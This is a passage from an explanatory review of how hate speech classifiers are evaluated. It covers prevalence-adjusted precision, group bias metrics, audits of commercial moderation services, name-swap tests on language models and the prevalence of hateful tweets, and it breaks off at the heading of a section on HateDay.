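TP is the number of hateful posts flagged, and FP is the number of non-hateful posts flagged. The hateful share is *p_test* in the test set and *p_real* where the classifier will run. An equal-cell sample of the invented corpus has 400 hateful and 400 non-hateful posts, so *p_test* is 0.5. The freer classifier flags 320 of the hateful posts and 20 of the non-hateful ones, so its precision, TP / (TP + FP), is 320 / 340, or 94%. To estimate its precision when only 0.7% of posts are hateful, the evaluator multiplies TP by *p_real* / *p_test*, which is 0.014, and FP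 by (1 − *p_real*) / (1 − *p_test*), which is 1.986. The adjusted precision is 4.48 / (4.48 + 39.72), or 10%.

The formula almost doubles the 20 false positives and reduces the 320 correct flags to fewer than five, so nearly all the uncertainty in the adjusted precision comes from the false positives. With 20 false positives among 400 non-hateful posts, the false-positive rate has a margin of error of about 2 percentage points, so the adjusted precision could be from about 7% to 16%.

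The uncertainty is greater for better classifiers because they make fewer false positives to count. The cautious classifier would flag four of the 400 harmless posts, giving an adjusted precision of 30% with a plausible range of about 14% to 61%. A classifier that flagged none of the 400 would have an adjusted precision of 100% at every prevalence, but its true false-positive rate could still be as high as 0.75%. With a recall of 0.80, its precision would then be 43%.

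Brabec, Komárek and colleagues give a general limit on this error. They divide the margin of error for recall by the recall, and the margin for the false-positive rate by that rate. The range of possible precision is never wider than the larger of the two results, whatever the prevalence. For example, if the false-positive rate is 0.1% with a margin of 0.05 percentage points, and recall is 0.60 with a margin of 0.06, the limit is 0.5. The widest range is actually 0.31, which is still too wide to be much use. They also point out that 10,000 negative examples yield only ten false positives at a rate of 0.1%, so one or two more or fewer noticeably change the estimate.

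This affects how an evaluator should build the test set. In 2018, Brabec and Machlica advised making it as close as possible to the real distribution, ideally without any sampling. In the 2020 paper, they and two other researchers instead recommend keeping all available examples and adjusting the metrics. They tested this with a classifier that picked out images of one kind of lizard, which made up 0.1% of the dataset. To estimate precision if those images made up 1%, they either adjusted the results from the whole dataset or discarded other images until the lizard images reached that share. Discarding left 5,000 images, and the precision–recall curves varied considerably over 30 random draws. For hate speech, this is a reason to keep far more harmless posts than hateful ones in a test set.

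### A check against real data

Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, compare the formula's predictions with measured precision. They used price data, not hate speech or any other text. Their program detects economic announcements from sudden moves in S&P 500 futures, and they checked its detections against official release dates.

The same detector ran on three sets of candidate dates:

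| Candidate dates | Number | Share with a real announcement | Measured precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Federal Reserve meetings | 140 | 100% | 1.000 |
| First Fridays of the month (jobs reports) | 200 | 82% | 0.910 |
| Business days 6–16 of the month (inflation reports) | 1,569 | 10.5% | 0.183 |

The formula predicts a precision of 0.177 on the inflation dates, close to the measured 0.183. Averaging the first two results, which assumes that precision carries over unchanged, would give 0.955.

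The close match tests only the theoretical false-positive rate. Huang and colleagues derived that rate, 0.361, from theory, but they measured the recall, about 0.66, on the inflation dates themselves. If both rates had come from the same data as the precision, the formula would have been true by definition. An evaluator who had only the first two sets would have measured an average recall of about 0.79 and a false-positive rate of about 0.31, the latter based on just 36 dates without an announcement. Those rates predict a precision of 0.23, which is off by about a quarter but far closer than 0.955.

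Recall also varied between the sets, from 0.90 on the Federal Reserve dates to about 0.66 on the inflation dates. The detector was the same throughout, so the announcements must have differed in how easy they were to detect.

### When recall and the false-positive rate change too

The adjustment assumes that hateful posts on the platform resemble those in the test set, that harmless posts do too, and that only the ratio of hateful to harmless posts differs. Statisticians call this label shift. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, define it as a change in how common each class is while the distribution of features within each class stays fixed. Recall, the false-positive rate and ROC AUC can all change if the assumption fails.

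Webb and Ting (2005), in *On the Application of ROC Analysis to Predict Classification Performance*, warned that ROC analysis fails when a class contains subclasses whose frequencies change at different rates. Fawcett and Flach (2005), in *A Response to Webb and Ting's On the Application of ROC Analysis*, argued that the warning was overstated because in many domains the class determines the features. If an infection spreads, for example, more people have it but the symptoms stay the same. But they conceded the point about subclasses and gave the example of phone fraud, where both legitimate customers and fraudsters include several types of user who behave differently.

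Target groups are subclasses of this kind. Model A's recall falls from 0.830 to 0.763 when the groups are made equal in size, even though the posts within each group stay the same. Adjusting precision for prevalence alone would not correct this difference, so the evaluator also needs to weight the groups by their shares on the platform.

Harmless posts can also differ in kind. Suppose a classifier with a recall of 0.80 flags 1% of neutral posts and 30% of offensive ones. If the test set's harmless posts are all neutral, its precision is 36% when adjusted to a platform where 0.7% of posts are hateful. But if 5% of the harmless posts on the platform are offensive, the false-positive rate there is 2.45% and the true precision is 19%. In real tweets, Tonneau and colleagues found that offensive ones outnumbered hateful ones by ratios ranging from 2.5 to 1 in French to 19 to 1 in Portuguese. Offensive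 tweets also made up about a third of the 50 tweets that the best classifier for each language or country scored as most hateful.

Surana shows how much the choice of harmless comments can change a classifier's score on Civil Comments. A standard classifier had a ROC AUC of 0.940 on the whole test set. Surana then tested it on toxic comments that mention no identity group and harmless comments that mention a particular one. ROC AUC was 0.912 when the harmless comments mentioned Christians and 0.764 when they mentioned Black people. The drop occurs because the classifier gives harmless comments higher toxicity scores when they mention certain groups. A change in the ratio of toxic to harmless comments can't explain it, because ROC AUC doesn't depend on that ratio.

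This choice also reversed the ranking of two versions of the classifier. Surana trained the second version to give more weight to rare combinations of group and label. It scored lower than the first on the whole test set (0.926 against 0.940), but higher for all eight groups when the harmless comments mentioned the group. For white people, for example, ROC AUC rose from 0.780 to 0.884. But when the toxic comments mentioned white people and the harmless ones mentioned no group, ROC AUC fell from 0.948 to 0.830.

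Medical researchers call this problem the spectrum effect. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) gives a hypothetical example of a test for bacterial infection. One study compares infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with patients from an orthopaedic clinic, and finds a recall of 97% and a false-positive rate of 3%. Another study tests the general population, which includes more borderline cases, and finds a recall of 72% and a false-positive rate of 8%. At a prevalence of 10%, the formula gives a precision of 78% for the first study and 50% for the second. A hate speech test set could have the same flaw if its hateful posts come from extremist forums and its harmless ones from ordinary conversation.

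A balanced test set can also underestimate a classifier's precision. It may contain only posts that mention one of the target groups, while most posts on a platform mention none. About nine in ten of Surana's test comments mention no identity group, and the standard classifier made fewer errors on them than on comments about any of the eight groups. Suppose 95% of the harmless posts on a platform mention no group, and the freer classifier flags 0.5% of those but 5% of the harmless posts that do mention one. Its false-positive rate on the platform is then about 0.7%. At a prevalence of 0.7%, its precision is 44%, compared with the 10% estimated from the balanced test set.

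## Do score gaps between groups on a balanced test set show bias?

A classifier tested on a balanced set usually does better on some groups than on others. If it catches 96% of the attacks on one group and 59% of those on another, it protects the second group less well on those posts, whatever the cause. Bias, more narrowly, means that the classifier would classify the same post differently if it were about another group. A gap can also arise because attacks on one group are harder to recognise, because annotators labelled that group's posts less reliably, or by chance.

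Chance can produce large gaps when there are many groups. Suppose a classifier's true recall is 80% for each of ten groups. The highest and lowest measured recalls would typically differ by about 5 percentage points with 666 hateful posts per group, and by about 12 points with 100.

### An audit of five commercial services

Between March and August 2024, Hartmann and colleagues tested Amazon Comprehend, Google's Natural Language API, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator, OpenAI's moderation service and Perspective. OpenAI has since released a newer moderation model, which Becker and colleagues tested in 2026, and the other services may also have changed, so the figures describe the 2024 versions.

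The posts came from Civil Comments, HateXplain, SBIC and ToxiGen. The auditors balanced hateful and harmless posts within each of eight groups, but the groups differ in size. The Civil Comments sample has 6,170 comments about women and 130 about Latinx people. The table shows error rates on each corpus as a whole. The number before the slash is the percentage of harmless posts wrongly flagged, and the number after it is the percentage of hateful posts missed.

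| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5 / 8.1 | 44.2 / 20.0 | 12.9 / 25.1 | 7.2 / 51.9 |
| Google | 58.4 / 1.8 | 76.8 / 4.0 | 50.3 / 22.4 | 39.1 / 35.5 |
| Microsoft | 20.4 / 28.1 | 61.2 / 10.3 | 32.0 / 42.0 | 16.4 / 63.9 |
| OpenAI | 17.1 / 25.6 | 41.1 / 8.9 | 9.0 / 53.4 | 5.6 / 33.2 |
| Perspective | 3.3 / 20.9 | 42.3 / 20.6 | 21.8 / 55.0 | 1.2 / 75.4 |

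The choice of corpus affects the results as much as the choice of service. Amazon's service wrongly flagged 7% of the harmless posts in ToxiGen and 44% of those in HateXplain. Perspective did best on Civil Comments, which its maker, Jigsaw, also published, with a ROC AUC of 0.97 compared with 0.70 on HateXplain.

Two of the published figures look doubtful. OpenAI's error rates on ToxiGen would give an accuracy of about 81% on a balanced set, but the reported accuracy is 70.3%. That accuracy implies that the service missed about 54% of the hateful posts, not 33%. Hartmann and colleagues describe all four sets as balanced, but the accuracies on HateXplain imply that about 59% of its posts were hateful. An imbalance would affect accuracy and F1, but not the error rates in the table.

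The services tended to wrongly flag harmless posts about Black and LGBTQIA+ people. Most also missed many attacks on disabled people. Microsoft's service, in particular, missed attacks on Asian and Latinx people.

The most extreme result came from Google's service on ToxiGen. It flagged 385 of 400 posts about Jews, although only 200 of the 400 were hateful. Even if it caught every hateful post, it must have flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones, a false-positive rate of at least 92.5%. Depending on how many hateful posts it caught, its F1 would still be between 0.63 and 0.68, about the same as for a program that flags everything.

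The way Hartmann and colleagues combined Google's scores may explain much of what looks like severe bias. Google's service scores topics such as religion, health and finance, as well as insults and toxicity. The auditors chose the categories that best matched each dataset and took the highest score among them. Their list of Google's categories includes "Religion & belief" and "Health". If those counted towards the maximum, a harmless post about Judaism could get a high score just for mentioning religion.

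Two other results fit this explanation. In each of the three corpora with published group scores, Google's service did worst on Jews, Muslims and, where the corpus covered them, disabled people. The words that contributed most to its false positives include "tax", "weapon" and "hindu", which indicate a topic more than hostility. But the auditors report that the false-positive rate stayed high in several configurations, so the choice of categories may not be the whole explanation.

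### What the group metrics compare

The audit compares groups mainly by pinned AUC, a metric that Dixon and colleagues introduced in 2018. To calculate it, an evaluator mixes posts about one group with an equal number drawn at random from the whole dataset, then measures ROC AUC on the mixture.

In the pairs that ROC AUC compares, either post can be about the group or come from the wider sample, so the mixture contains four kinds of pair. In 2019, Borkan and colleagues defined separate metrics for the three kinds that involve the group. Suppose a classifier gives eight comments these scores:

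| | Toxic comments | Harmless comments |
|---|---|---|
| About the group | 0.95, 0.80 | 0.70, 0.40 |
| Other comments | 0.90, 0.60 | 0.30, 0.10 |

Each metric is the share of pairs in which the toxic comment has the higher score:

- Subgroup AUC compares toxic and harmless comments about the group. All four pairs are in the right order, so it is 1.
- BPSN AUC ("background positive, subgroup negative") compares other toxic comments with harmless comments about the group. The toxic comment at 0.60 ranks below the harmless one at 0.70, so it is 0.75. A low value means that the classifier scores harmless comments about the group too high.
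- BNSP AUC ("background negative, subgroup positive") compares toxic comments about the group with other harmless comments. Here it is 1. A low value means that the classifier scores attacks on the group too low.

Pinned AUC pools all eight comments. Only one of the sixteen pairs is in the wrong order, so pinned AUC is 0.94 and the problem is easy to overlook.

Pinned AUC has a more serious flaw when groups differ in their share of toxic comments. Suppose the classifier behaves as before, but only 10% of the comments about the group are toxic, compared with half of the other comments. Most pairs then involve a harmless comment about the group, and pinned AUC falls to 0.87. If 90% of the comments about the group were toxic, it would rise to 0.99. Balancing the classes within each group, as in the audit, removes this problem, but pinned AUC still averages different kinds of error together.

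The next table averages the published pinned AUCs over the five services. HateXplain has no results for two groups.

| Target group | Civil Comments | HateXplain | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latinx people | 0.83 | – | 0.72 |
| Asian people | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Women | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Disabled people | 0.77 | – | 0.73 |
| Jews | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Muslims | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Black people | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
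| LGBTQIA+ people | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.67 |

LGBTQIA+ people have the lowest average in two corpora and the highest in the third. The services were the same throughout, so much of the difference between groups must depend on which posts each corpus contains. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that the services moderated posts about women most accurately, followed by those about Black people. The averages give some support to ranking women first, but not to ranking Black people second.

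### A good overall score with large errors underneath

The metrics from Borkan and colleagues are more informative in Surana's study of Civil Comments. The standard classifier, a small language model called DistilBERT, had an overall ROC AUC of 0.940 and misclassified 5.35% of the test comments. These scores mostly reflect its performance on comments that mention no identity group. The error gap in the table is the error rate on comments about a group minus the rate on comments that mention no group, in percentage points.

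| Group mentioned | Comments | Subgroup AUC | BPSN AUC | BNSP AUC | Error gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White people | 276 | 0.763 | 0.780 | 0.948 | 19.9 |
| Black people | 146 | 0.756 | 0.764 | – | 16.7 |
| Gay and lesbian people | 129 | 0.848 | 0.801 | – | 16.5 |
| Jewish people | 83 | 0.885 | 0.850 | – | 11.6 |
| Muslims | 247 | 0.868 | 0.823 | – | 9.3 |
| Men | 506 | 0.910 | 0.865 | 0.964 | 5.1 |
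| Christians | 474 | 0.933 | 0.912 | 0.951 | 3.8 |
| Women | 566 | 0.902 | 0.880 | 0.954 | 3.6 |

For white people, the low BPSN AUC and high BNSP AUC show that the classifier gives comments higher scores when they mention the group. For example, it gave 0.68 to the harmless comment "Cops shoot white folks about half as often as black folks." The low subgroup AUC shows that the classifier is also worse at telling toxic from harmless comments within this group. Adding the same amount to every score could not cause this, because it would leave the order of the group's comments unchanged.

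The error gap is weaker evidence of bias because it also depends on class mix, the share of each group's comments that are toxic. In the full Civil Comments data, 19.7% of the comments about Black people are toxic, compared with 5.6% of those about Christians. A classifier with a recall of 60% and a false-positive rate of 3% for both groups would misclassify about 10% of the first group's comments and 5% of the second's. The actual difference was 13 points, so class mix probably accounts for only part of it, and an equal-cell test set would remove that part.

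Surana also measured calibration. If a classifier is well calibrated, about 85% of the comments it scores at 0.85 are toxic. The average calibration error was 0.013 on the whole test set, 0.039 on comments about women and 0.144 on those about Jewish people.

Small samples probably exaggerate these differences. The method sorts comments into 15 bins by score and compares each bin's average score with its share of toxic comments. There are only 83 comments about Jewish people, fewer than six per bin on average, so even a perfectly calibrated classifier would show a sizeable error. Equal group sizes would make this comparison fairer, though they aren't needed for comparing recall.

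None of the attempted remedies closed the gaps. Training the classifier to give rare groups more weight improved its BPSN AUCs but left its subgroup AUCs about the same. The retrained classifier also made some mistakes with more confidence, scoring 10.4% of harmless comments about white people above 0.9, up from 0.5%. Setting a separate threshold for each group barely changed the error gap for white people and slightly widened the one for Muslims.

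Leaving uncertain cases to a human moderator helped some groups more than others. When the standard classifier skipped the 30% of comments it was least confident about, its overall error rate fell to 0.75%. The error gap for white people was still 11.4 points because the classifier was confident in many of its mistakes for that group.

### Equal counts do not mean equal difficulty

Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that comparing error rates assumes the groups' posts are similar. If one group's posts include more borderline cases, its error rates will be higher even if the classifier treats every group alike.

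Hate speech differs by target group. In the corpora that Yoder and colleagues assembled, typical words in hateful posts include "oven" and "gas" for Jews, "terrorist" and "bomb" for Muslims and Arabs, and "bathroom" for LGBTQ+ people. They trained a separate DistilBERT classifier on each group's posts and tested it on other posts about the same group. Every corpus was 30% hateful, so class mix can't explain the differences in F1 between groups.

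| Target group | Training posts | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Jews | 5,080 | 0.80 |
| Black people | 17,664 | 0.78 |
| Muslims and Arabs | 13,712 | 0.77 |
| LGBTQ+ people | 10,544 | 0.72 |
| Asian people | 7,968 | 0.72 |
| White people | 2,328 | 0.71 |
| Women | 27,960 | 0.70 |
| Latinx people | 7,016 | 0.68 |
| Christians | 1,816 | 0.52 |
| Men | 1,832 | 0.47 |

A lack of training data probably explains some of the low scores. The classifier trained on posts about women had an F1 of 0.59 on posts about men, higher than the classifier trained on the small corpus of posts about men. But the classifier for posts about Jews scored higher than the one for posts about women, even though it had less than a fifth as many training posts, so attacks on some groups seem easier to learn.

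Training data about one kind of group also helps a classifier more with similar groups than with dissimilar ones. A classifier trained on attacks involving race or ethnicity had an F1 of 0.74 on attacks involving religion, but only 0.42 on those involving gender or sexuality. A gap on a balanced test set can therefore mean that the classifier's training data covered some kinds of attack poorly, which is a different fault from reacting to a group's name.

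The groups ranked differently when Debevc and colleagues tested prompted language models on the same corpora. Black people had the second-highest F1 in the table above but the second-lowest average ROC AUC for the language models, while Christians went from second-lowest to second-highest. The comparison is inexact because the metrics and class shares differ, but it suggests that no group's posts are easy or hard for every classifier. One possible reason is that a classifier trained on a corpus can learn its annotators' habits, while a prompted model relies on what it learned elsewhere.

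Emotional tone may also cause score gaps. Jin, Wanner and Koya (*Disentangling Hate Across Target Identities*, 2024) studied GPT-HateCheck, a set of about 4,600 texts that GPT-3.5 generated about the seven groups in HateCheck. They used GPT-4o to label the emotions in each text, then measured how accurately five classifiers classified the harmless texts.

| Classifier | Harmless texts, positive emotion | Harmless texts, negative emotion |
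|---|---|---|
| HateBERT | 91% | 32% |
| ToxDect-roberta | 85% | 48% |
| Perspective | 95% | 83% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 94% | 85% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 98% | 94% |

Many of the harmless texts with a negative tone express sadness about hate speech or disapproval of it. Emotions also varied by group. Sadness stood out in harmless texts about Black people, and love stood out in those about gay people. A classifier that mistakes sadness for hate could therefore have a higher false-positive rate on texts about Black people without reacting to the word "Black".

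Jin and colleagues also scored how warm and how competent each text made the group seem, two dimensions psychologists use to describe stereotypes. Perspective was most accurate on texts with extreme scores and did poorly on mild ones. Some hateful texts about women and disabled people portrayed them as incompetent but warmer than other hateful texts did, so a test set with equal numbers of posts per group may still contain more of this patronising hate for some groups than for others. The emotion and stereotype scores both came from language models and contain some errors, and people may write differently from GPT-3.5.

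Unreliable labels can also create gaps. Suppose a classifier has a true recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5% for each of two groups, but 10% of the posts labelled hateful in one group are actually harmless. Its measured recall for that group falls to 72.5%, even though its true error rates are the same for both groups.

Some of the errors counted in the commercial audit may have been labeling mistakes. Hartmann and colleagues reread samples of 928 false positives and 1,086 missed posts from ToxiGen and HateXplain. They judged that 2% to 13% of the false positives were hateful and that 7% to 12% of the missed posts were not, depending on the service. They were unsure about another 9% to 18%. They don't break these figures down by group, so the effect on particular gaps is unknown.

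### Changing only the group's name

An evaluator can test for bias more directly by changing only the group a sentence mentions. Jin and colleagues did this with 333 HateCheck templates, each with a version for all seven groups. They subtracted the median of the seven scores from each version's score. All five classifiers gave higher scores to sentences about gay people, Black people and Muslims, and lower scores to those about women and disabled people. ToxDect-roberta showed the largest effect, even though its makers had trained it specifically to reduce bias. On average, it scored sentences about Black people 0.34 above the median, on a scale from 0 to 1.

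They then subtracted each group's average effect from the classifier's scores to check how much of the gap on the more varied GPT-HateCheck texts came from these reactions to names. The table shows how this affected Perspective's recall.

| Target group | Original recall | After subtracting the name effect |
|---|---|---|
| Black people | 97% | 84% |
| Gay people | 95% | 86% |
| Muslims | 95% | 94% |
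| Trans people | 85% | 82% |
| Women | 62% | 78% |
| Immigrants | 58% | 69% |
| Disabled people | 55% | 75% |

Correcting for reactions to names reduced the difference between Perspective's highest and lowest recall from 42 points to 25, so these reactions seem to explain much, but not all, of the gap. The same correction did little for ToxDect-roberta and Llama Guard 3, whose scores are mostly close to 0 or 1.

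Hartmann and colleagues ran a similar test but compared each marginalised group with a dominant one, such as Muslims with Christians or women with men. They used 34 pairs of words in short artificial sentences and in posts from HateXplain. Words for LGBTQIA+ people raised scores for every service in both sets. The effect was much stronger for "gay" (0.24) than for "LGBTQ+" (0.05). Names for women and Black people had little effect, and Latinx names usually lowered scores.

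The two studies seem to disagree about Black people, but they use different points of comparison. In one example from the audit, the services gave "Being Black is fun" an average score of 0.31. The same sentence scored 0.33 with "White", 0.16 with "Female" and 0.18 with "Male". The services therefore seem to treat Black people fairly compared with white people, even though they score the sentence about Black people much higher than the one about women. An evaluator should therefore say which groups a result compares.

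The choice of comparison could also explain a result that puzzled the auditors. Google's service did badly on posts about Muslims, but changing "Christian" to "Muslim" had no large effect on its scores. If any mention of religion raises the score, both words would raise it, and swapping them would change little.

The most detailed name-swapping test is the one by Wang and Song, who ran four current language models on 421 identical HateCheck templates in September 2026. For each group, they calculated:

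*excess error = the group's error rate − the average error rate of the other six groups on the same templates*

All four models had a balanced accuracy above 95% on HateCheck as a whole. The next table gives the excess share of hateful sentences that each model missed, in percentage points, with 95% ranges in brackets.

| Model | Women | Immigrants |
|---|---|---|
| Hy4 Preview | 8.3 (5.4 to 11.2) | 2.9 (1.0 to 5.1) |
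| DeepSeek Flash | 4.4 (2.3 to 6.6) | 0.8 (−0.6 to 2.3) |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 1.6 (0.4 to 3.1) | −0.2 (−1.0 to 0.7) |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 0.6 (−0.1 to 1.5) | −0.2 (−0.4 to 0.0) |

Hy4 missed about 10% of the hateful sentences about women, compared with under 2% on average for the other groups, which is strong evidence of bias.

The models' explanations suggest what went wrong. Hy4's explanation classed "I have so much disdain for these women" as personal dislike, but the same sentence about trans people as an attack on a protected group. This kind of contrast appeared in 22 of the 30 templates where Hy4 missed the version about women but caught others. A model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer, so Wang and Song treat these only as stated reasons.

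Some of the missed sentences are ambiguous. "Women like you" can insult one person, while "Muslims like you" more clearly brings in the person's religion. But Hy4 also missed "Women are just so sickening", which has no such ambiguity.

Giving the models HateCheck's definition of hate speech, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, did not close the gap for women. It fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points for Hy4 and from 4.4 to 2.6 for DeepSeek, but both changes were small enough to be due to chance. The definition doesn't mention immigration status, and Hy4's gap for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points.

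The false-positive gaps came mostly from what the test set contains. Across all of HateCheck's harmless sentences, GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of those about Black people and no more than 3.6% of those about any other group. Of the 13 false positives about Black people, eight contained reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes only for some groups. On identical templates, the excess for Black people fell to 3.6 points, with a range from 0.2 to 7.8. HateCheck has only 96 harmless templates, so this test could easily miss a moderate gap.

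Even if GLM has little bias against the word "Black", wrongly flagging reclaimed slurs still silences some Black users. Leaving out sentences with reclaimed slurs would make the groups more comparable but hide this problem. An evaluator can use identical sentences to test for bias and group-specific ones to find errors that affect particular communities, then report both results.

Name swaps work best with short, simple sentences and can produce nonsense in real posts. In one HateXplain post about Muslims and Christians, the swap produced a sentence in which "the christian world" attacks Christians. Name swaps also can't test slurs, stereotypes or coded phrases that apply to only one group. A large score gap between otherwise identical sentences is good evidence of bias, but a small gap doesn't show that a classifier treats real posts about each group equally well.

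### Measuring gaps without balancing the groups

An evaluator can also keep the groups' unequal shares of the test set and report the score gaps between them. *Evaluating LLMs for Detecting Demographic-Targeted Social Bias* (Majumdar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does this with 46,781 texts from twelve datasets, which cover stereotypes and gendered ideas about jobs as well as hate speech. About 70% of the texts are biased. Gender, race, sexual orientation and religion are the most common targets, and physical appearance is the rarest.

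Each model had to identify which of nine target categories a text attacked, if any. For every category, Majumdar and colleagues calculated how often the model missed an attack and how often it reported one that wasn't there. They then took the largest difference between any two categories. They also compared texts that attack two categories with texts that attack only one of the two. All figures in the table are in percentage points, and the last two columns show gaps in missed attacks for texts with two targets.

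| Model | Largest gap, missed attacks | Largest gap, false reports | Gender and sexual orientation | Gender and race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, prompted | 27.4 | 17.6 | 16.4 | 8.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B, prompted | 19.9 | 10.8 | 28.8 | 9.7 |
| RoBERTa-large, standard training | 30.7 | 2.9 | 71.3 | 54.8 |
| RoBERTa-large, reweighted training | 19.2 | 5.2 | 43.6 | 37.3 |
| DeBERTa-v2-XL, standard training | 31.2 | 3.0 | 39.3 | 56.4 |
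| DeBERTa-v2-XL, reweighted training | 20.8 | 4.0 | 27.8 | 30.5 |

For the two prompted models, each text came with ten labelled examples. The smaller RoBERTa and DeBERTa models were trained for the task. Reweighting their training data to offset the uneven shares reduced the gaps in missed attacks, but the gaps in false reports grew slightly.

The trained models did much worse on texts with two targets. After reweighting, RoBERTa-large had a smaller gap between single categories than Llama (19.2 points against 27.4), but a far larger gap for texts that attack both gender and sexual orientation (43.6 against 16.4). A test set that assigns each post to one primary group, like the one Debevc and colleagues built, can't show this weakness. But part of the gap may come from the task, since a model must identify two targets in these texts instead of one.

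Small samples for the rare categories are a particular problem here because the result is the largest difference among nine categories, so one unreliable estimate can determine it. The margin of error on Llama's 27.4-point gap is nearly 10 points.

The categories also come from different datasets, some much easier than others. The reweighted DeBERTa model had a perfect F1 for telling biased from unbiased texts in WinoQueer, which covers gender and sexual orientation, and in BEC-Pro, which covers gender and jobs. Its F1 was 0.77 on StereoSet, which covers nationality, among other categories. Majumdar and colleagues found that models did consistently worse on nationality and physical appearance, but neither category appears in the two easy datasets. Some of the gap between categories may therefore come from differences between datasets, which drawing equal numbers of texts per category would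 not remove.

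## How do classifiers perform when hate speech is as rare as on real platforms?

A balanced test set can show which groups a classifier works poorly for, but not what share of its flags would be wrong on a platform. An evaluator can estimate that share by adjusting the classifier's precision for how rare hate speech is on the platform, or measure it on a random sample of the platform's posts. Few researchers have used random samples, because annotators then spend nearly all their time on harmless posts. Most of the evidence comes from three studies of Twitter led by Manuel Tonneau of the University of Oxford: NaijaHate, which covers Nigeria; HateDay, which covers eight languages and four countries; and a 2026 follow-up to HateDay.

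### How rare hate speech is

*NAIJAHATE* (Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier estimates that 0.003% to 0.7% of posts on large platforms are hateful. In its own random sample of Nigerian tweets, 0.16% were hateful. HateDay's average is 0.7%, the top of the earlier range, and its samples range from 0.2% in Kenya to 1.7% in India.

The definition of hate speech accounts for much of this variation. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation on Twitter*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) labelled larger samples from the same day using Twitter's own policy. Unlike HateDay's definition, that policy leaves out political groups. The policy figures for the four countries are calculated from the published counts.

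| Sample | Hateful, HateDay definition | Hateful, Twitter's policy |
|---|---|---|
| India | 1.7% | 0.56% |
| German | 1.0% | 0.25% |
| United States | 0.5% | 0.17% |
| English | 0.4% | 0.19% |
| Indonesian | 0.3% | 0.12% |
| Nigeria | 0.3% | 0.17% |
| Kenya | 0.2% | 0.20% |

Under the policy, the average share of hateful tweets across the eight languages is 0.29%. The paper's main text gives 0.42%, but its counts are 706 hateful tweets out of 240,000, which is 0.29%. Political attacks explain most of the drop in German, where they made up 66% of the hate in HateDay. Without them, about 0.34% of German tweets would be hateful. The policy figure for Nigeria is very close to NaijaHate's 0.16%.

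Counting posts that contain words associated with hate speech gives much higher rates. *Kek, Cucks, and God Emperor Trump* (2016) found a word from a hate-speech dictionary in 2.2% of sampled tweets and in 8% to 12% of posts from most countries on 4chan's "Politically Incorrect" forum. But a post can contain such a word without attacking anyone.

Labelling errors matter more as hate speech gets rarer. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how Pinterest measures violations. They calculate that if 0.1% of content breaks a rule and the labeller wrongly marks 0.1% of the rest, about half of the violations it reports are false. Human annotators make mistakes too. If their majority vote were wrong on 0.1% of harmless tweets, about a seventh of the tweets labelled as hate speech in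 HateDay would be harmless, as would more than half of those in NaijaHate.

Platforms may also remove posts before researchers collect them. NaijaHate comes from users' timelines and includes tweets from as far back as 2007, so it lacks anything deleted before collection. This may not affect prevalence much, because in the 2026 study about 20% of hateful tweets had disappeared after five months, and harmless tweets had disappeared at nearly the same rate.

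HateDay's tweets were collected about ten minutes after posting, which left little time for moderation. To check for very early removals, Tonneau and colleagues searched the day's tweets for nine explicit phrases, such as calls to kill all members of a group. They found 90 matches, of which five were real calls for violence, and concluded that early moderation was minimal. However, this search can't determine how many such tweets Twitter had already blocked.

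Prevalence can also change over time. HateDay covers 21 September 2022, about a month before Elon Musk bought Twitter, and *Auditing Elon Musk's Impact on Hate Speech and Bots* (2023) found that the volume of hateful tweets rose sharply after the purchase. Platforms also often use a different measure. Pinterest counts the share of views that go to violating content, and keeps the absolute levels for sensitive policies confidential. The share of views could differ widely from the share of posts, since two thirds of the hateful tweets in the 2026 study got no likes, replies or shares in their first ten minutes.

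### NaijaHate: one country, three test sets

NaijaHate tests the same classifiers on three sets of Nigerian tweets, which makes it useful for comparing sampling methods. To get enough hate speech for training, Tonneau and colleagues first labelled 1,607 tweets found with lists of slurs and group names. They then trained a classifier on these, labelled 100 of the tweets it scored highly, added them to the training data and repeated the process 25 times. Together, the two parts have 4,012 labelled tweets, about 28% of them hateful.

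The test sets were:

- A held-out tenth of these 4,012 tweets.
- A "top-scored" set of 1,965 tweets, made by running ten classifiers on 100 million other tweets and labelling the 200 that each one scored highest. Half of them are hateful.
- A random sample of 29,999 tweets, of which 49 are hateful.

The table gives average precision as a percentage. All but the last two classifiers were trained on NaijaHate.

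| Classifier | Held-out | Top-scored | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTweet | 83.6 | 88.5 | 34.0 |
| NaijaXLM-T | 83.4 | 89.3 | 33.7 |
| DeBERTaV3 | 82.3 | 85.3 | 29.7 |
| XLM-R | 76.7 | 83.6 | 22.1 |
| HateBERT | 67.8 | 78.6 | 7.6 |
| mDeBERTaV3 | 29.2 | 49.6 | 0.2 |
| Perspective | – | 60.2 | 4.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | – | 60.3 | 3.1 |

The classifiers rank similarly in all three columns, but the gaps between them change. HateBERT is about 7 points behind DeBERTaV3 on the top-scored tweets and 22 behind on the random ones, where DeBERTaV3's score is nearly four times as high. An evaluator who saw only the top-scored results might reasonably pick HateBERT if it were cheaper to run.

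Training data from another country was a poor substitute for local data. A classifier trained on HateXplain, which contains mostly American English, reached 84.2% on HateXplain's own held-out posts but only 0.6% on random Nigerian tweets. One reason was that it gave very high hate scores to tweets with a common Hausa greeting, which contains a word used as an antisemitic slur in the US.

### HateDay: twelve random samples

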